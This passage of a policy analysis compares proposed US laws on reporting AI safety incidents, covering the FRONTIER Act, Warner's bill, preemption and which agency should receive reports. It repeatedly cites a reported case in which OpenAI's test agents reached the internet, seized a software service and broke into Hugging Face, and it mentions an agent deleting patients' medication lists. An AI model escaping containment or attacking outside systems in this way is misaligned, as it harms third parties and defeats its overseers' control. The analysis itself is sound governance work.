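The only proposal that would clearly have made CAISI the national receiver is the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in early June. Developers would have sent CAISI their incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The draft would also have put CAISI into law within the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

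CAISI would also have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check whether large developers were controlling catastrophic risks. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, Trahan's office called CAISI the "lead administrator" of the whole safety regime. The money would have solved some of CAISI's problems staffing a night desk, but licensing auditors would have made it much more like a regulator.

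Obernolte and Trahan then replaced the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with four other sponsors. The bill would give the duties that the draft proposed for CAISI to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint.

The FRONTIER Act covers developers that have trained or started to train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They would have to report much the same four kinds of critical safety incident as in California: interference with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and dangerous deception of the developer. But a stolen model or a loss of control would count even if nobody was injured. The 72 hours would start when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The sponsors did not define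 "loss of control", so developers and officials would probably argue about that phrase more than any other in the bill.

Like California, the sponsors would send the most urgent reports to someone else. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency, but the Under Secretary might hear about it two days later. After the hypothetical Friday-night theft of a model's weights, the developer could wait until Monday night to report it.

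The bill has some practical strengths. Large developers would have to register and give the Under Secretary three points of contact, so officials would have people to call at night. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially through the same system as developers. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer and omit from the annual summary for Congress any details that could help an attacker. But the bill has no instructions for acknowledging a report, judging its urgency, passing it to another agency or warning other companies.

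The FRONTIER Act also does very little to create the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and creates the new Under Secretary only through a definition. The bill drops the special hiring powers and the $100 million a year. Large developers would pay a fee, but it would cover only the cost of registration. The post is also pessimistic about CAISI, citing recent departures, but doubts that a new office in the same department would be better. That doubt seems right for the first year or two, because a new Under Secretary would start with no evaluators and no contacts at the developers unless the Secretary moved CAISI's staff across.

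The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, hoped to add language on containing models. There is no public sign that the vote took place.

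### Voluntary proposals

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would instead give NIST's director a year to set up a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents and open a public database of them, with CISA's help. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could all submit reports.

Warner's bill has the widest definition of a safety incident, covering any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. The hospital agent's deletion of 4,000 patients' medication lists would count, and the hospital could report it without waiting for the developer. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act would probably exclude it, because the agent misread its instructions and wasn't trying to escape anyone's control.

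NIST would give all reports of the same event a single identifier and look for causes in the model, its deployment and its use. It would consult the developer before publishing and anonymize the people and organizations affected unless they agreed to be named. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, but the reporting section does not stop a regulator from using them.

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) compares the system to aviation safety reporting. The resemblance is partial, because a pilot who reports to NASA can gain immunity from a fine, and Warner offers nothing similar. NIST would also run a second large database while it struggles with its database of software flaws. Warner recognizes this problem and would give NIST 180 days to write a plan for reforming the older database and start using AI to process its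 entries.

Part of his bill is mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, or pay at least $100,000 a day. NIST would report violators to the Attorney General.

The Federation of American Scientists and Americans for Responsible Innovation have also proposed a voluntary reporting hub. A hub could start sooner than a compulsory system because nobody would have to settle penalties or thresholds first. But it would depend on developers choosing to report their own failures, so it would work better alongside a duty to report than in place of one.

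### Other bills in play

The House Science Committee has advanced a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, that would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A June version would give the Secretary of Commerce three months to appoint a director (House Science Committee, 2026). The bill would give CAISI the permanent legal footing it lacks, and Congress could later add a mandate to receive incident reports. If the FRONTIER Act also passed, the result could be an awkward split, with CAISI testing models in one part of Commerce and an Under Secretary receiving incident reports in another.

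On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They are still asking experts for comments and have not released the text of the bill. (Warner has a bill with the same short name, but it deals with sexual images made by AI.)

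Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would matter to a receiver mainly because an official who learned of a dangerous incident would need a judge's approval before anyone could make the developer stop.

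Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. As majority leader, Thune could bring a bill to the Senate floor if the three agreed on one.

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House had taken up none of them by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in Congress that month and described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

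### The Hugging Face incident under three bills

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, cosponsor Erin Houchin called the escape of OpenAI's agents "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The table shows what three of the bills would have required if each had been in force by May 2026, with its regulations finished and OpenAI's models covered.

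| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the break-in reportable? | Almost certainly | Probably, as a loss of control | Yes, if OpenAI chose to report it |
| Deadline, counting from 20 July | 27 July at the latest | 23 July | None |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | NIST |
| What the recipient could do next | Share the report, demand updates and inform Congress | Order an outside assessment and advise the Secretary on an emergency order | Connect related reports, study the causes and publish an anonymized account |

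Moran's bill probably wouldn't exclude the attack by OpenAI's agents, though OpenAI might have argued that they were only doing what its hacking test required. The bill excludes behavior that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to bring it out, but only if the model isn't in production use and the behavior doesn't suggest that it would act similarly there. OpenAI designed the test to measure its agents' hacking skills, not to see whether they would attack a real company.

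Reports on the earlier warnings would have mattered more. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet. A report on that would have been due around 2 June, more than five weeks before the break-in. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over a software service. That report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. The Secretary could have required a faster report, but only by recognizing a crashed server as a continuing danger.

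The FRONTIER Act's shorter deadline would have produced earlier reports if OpenAI had regarded those warnings as losses of control. It might not have, since the staff who saw agents scanning the company's network in June advised that the test could continue, which suggests they did not believe they had lost control.

Hugging Face could have reported the attack through the bill's public channel before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" review reports from the public, so its report might have waited for review.

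Once the cause was clear, the Under Secretary could have ordered a licensed auditor to assess OpenAI. The bill allows this for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. An order to stop the tests would have been harder to justify. Only the Secretary could issue one, and only for an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in was far less serious than that. The Secretary could have argued that the agents might target a hospital or a power company next, but would have had to do so before the tests restarted on 7 July, when even OpenAI didn't understand what had gone wrong.

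Warner's bill would have been weakest at getting OpenAI to report and perhaps best at combining the reports afterward. Hugging Face, OpenAI and JFrog, which makes the software service, could each have told NIST what they knew, and NIST would have filed all three reports under one identifier.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, though he warns that future incidents may escape the rules. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The company apparently had no such duty to tell officials in the United States, even though it is American and the attack began on its own computers.

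### Should a federal duty override state law?

The public argument about these bills has mostly been about preemption, which means stopping states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. The June draft's three-year preemption would have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development. Industry wanted this because following many different state laws is expensive, and Trump's officials wanted it too. But some activists on both the left and the right want strong state rules, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

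In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan limited the override of state law to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower version in a statement posted by Capitol Releases. But the act drops the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it.

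The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. Its sponsors evidently mean this to cover existing state laws, although the wording could be read as sparing them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

On incident reporting alone, the trade looks fairly good for the public. Developers would have to report within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and would have to report a theft even if it had not yet hurt anyone. They would write one report instead of three when their engineers have more urgent work. Any state's attorney general could ask for copies and sue a developer that failed to report.

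Two details of the bill cause problems. The override has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way of receiving reports. For up to six months, California might be unable to enforce its reporting law while developers had no federal office to report to. The copies would also go to state attorneys general, but California's reports now go to its Office of Emergency Services. An attorney general's office is suited to bringing lawsuits and would be less useful in an emergency, such as an AI agent interfering with the water supply. Congress could fix both problems by delaying the override until the federal system was working and letting each state choose who gets its copies.

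Critics' deeper objection is that Congress may set a bad standard and leave it unchanged for years. California has already found that its threshold missed the Hugging Face incident, and it could raise its standards next year if federal law allowed. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for this reason. Moran's bill doesn't override state reporting duties either, so developers would have to report to both the federal government and the states. Given how little anyone yet knows about which AI incidents matter, it seems sensible to let states ask for more, as long as they accept the federal form where the requirements overlap.

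### Too many reports, and too many readers

Moran's bill could produce far more reports than he probably intends. His first category includes any behavior suggesting that a model is trying to get around a safeguard. If a model did that once in every million conversations, and people held a billion conversations with it a day, its developer would have 1,000 possible reports daily. Two of the other categories cover dangerous capabilities even when nothing has happened, so most new frontier models might qualify as soon as their developers finished testing them. Penalties of up to $2 million a day would lead a cautious lawyer to report everything.

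The Secretary could prevent much of this. Moran's proposal would require clear categories and as little duplication as possible, and the Secretary might let developers group minor events into a monthly summary. That would keep patterns visible without letting reports of evasive chatbots obscure another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Reports on capabilities could go straight to CAISI's evaluators, who already study them, leaving the duty officer free for incidents. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower list but adds a quarterly report from large developers on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. The report would add a limited burden because the developers would have to assess those risks anyway.

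Sensitive reports could also leak. Under Moran's bill, ten people in Congress would hear about the most dangerous incidents within 48 hours, possibly while an intruder was still inside a developer's network. But the Secretary would only have to inform them of each report and could leave out the technical details. Telling Congress would also prevent Commerce from hiding an embarrassing report, which is a reasonable concern given that the government has reportedly limited what CAISI may publish.

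The FRONTIER Act could spread reports more widely, because every state attorney general could opt in to receive them. Trahan's office defended the same arrangement in the June draft by arguing that the federal government should not be "a single point of failure". That is a good reason to give states enforcement powers, but states don't need a description of an unpatched flaw to use those powers. They could receive a short notice first and the details after the developer had fixed the flaw.

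The FRONTIER Act also seems to have a drafting gap, because it exempts auditors' reports and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act but not incident reports. Officials would have to limit access to incident reports and could probably withhold many of them as confidential business information, but a developer's lawyers would much prefer an explicit protection. Moran has already written one that Obernolte and Trahan could copy.

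### Helping developers and policing them

Developers may hesitate to ask an agency for help during an incident if that agency can also punish them. The bills handle this in different ways.

Moran would let the Secretary receive reports, investigate whether a developer had reported properly, and impose fines. He would keep receiving reports separate from enforcement by limiting how officials may use them. Obernolte and Trahan would divide the roles more widely. The Under Secretary would receive reports, write rules and license auditors. The Attorney General and the states would sue for penalties, and the Secretary would decide on emergency orders after consulting the Under Secretary. But they place no limit on using a report against the developer that filed it, so an attorney general could read about a failure in the report and start building a case.

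The emergency powers are stronger than those in Anthropic's bill. The Secretary could suspend a model before having to defend the decision. A provisional order would normally come with a warning and a chance to fix the problem, and would expire within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could be punished by up to 10 years in prison.

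The same section would give developers some protection. Any federal official, including the president, would have to use it to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would know in advance which official could act on its report, what that official had to prove and which court would hear a challenge. After the June order against Anthropic, that predictability could encourage developers to report. Officials could still restrict a model for other reasons, however, and the export control bureau might well find grounds to do so.

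Some supporters of a single office would reply that separating the roles wastes time and expertise, because an official who has followed an incident from the first call is best placed to judge whether the developer's fix is adequate. Many regulators also already receive reports from the companies they oversee. This argument is strongest for emergencies and weakest for near misses, which a developer can usually keep to itself. The most promising approach would combine Moran's limits on the use of reports with the FRONTIER Act's division of roles.

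Employees also need protection from retaliation. The June draft would have given workers who suffered it their jobs back and twice their lost pay, but Obernolte and Trahan left this out of the FRONTIER Act. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the omission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, also objects, noting that any employee could use the bill's public reporting channel but might lose their job for it. Restoring the protection would cost the government very little and might bring in the reports managers least want to send.

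### Commerce, CISA or a new board

Commerce already has CAISI's evaluators, but it also has the export control bureau that developers may fear. An Under Secretary would outrank CAISI's director and might more easily get a quick answer from the NSA or the FBI. But the Under Secretary would also need staff to answer the telephone, and the FRONTIER Act contains no money for them.

CISA would probably be the better agency to notify first about a stolen model or an AI agent loose on someone's network, though not about a chatbot that had helped someone plan a biological attack. None of the bills that would make reporting compulsory names CISA as the receiver, perhaps partly because lawmakers think of AI incidents as a new problem and cyber incidents as an old one, although the case involving OpenAI's agents was both an AI incident and a cyber incident.

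A new board would be more independent than either. Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in a separate bill, which opponents blocked on 29 September, the day Trump published the White House Accord. GovAI makes a good case for independent investigations. Even the EU, which received a report on the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't require them. A board could conduct them, but like the review board that Egan and colleagues proposed, it would be little help on the first night of an emergency.

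The Secure AI Development Act includes another board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, which would develop tests and best practices. Its members would come from several agencies and outside government, including experts affiliated with AI companies. These experts would be useful for writing guidance, but no developer would want a competitor's employee to read about its security failures.

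The Defense Department is a fourth possibility, since one proposal would put an incident program there. That program would be in addition to the reporting process that the White House asked Emil Michael to design. According to Hoefer, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their own guidance on incidents the day after Michael got that assignment, so the government was working on incident reporting in at least two places without Congress.

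No single agency suits every kind of incident, so it would make sense to divide the work. CISA could take the first call, Commerce could assess the model, and a board could later investigate the most serious cases. Moran's bill comes closest to allowing the first two steps, because it would let the Secretary ask other agencies to help receive reports. But it would not require the Secretary to ask them or to put anyone in particular in charge, so a developer whose model was stolen would still have to find out whom to call.
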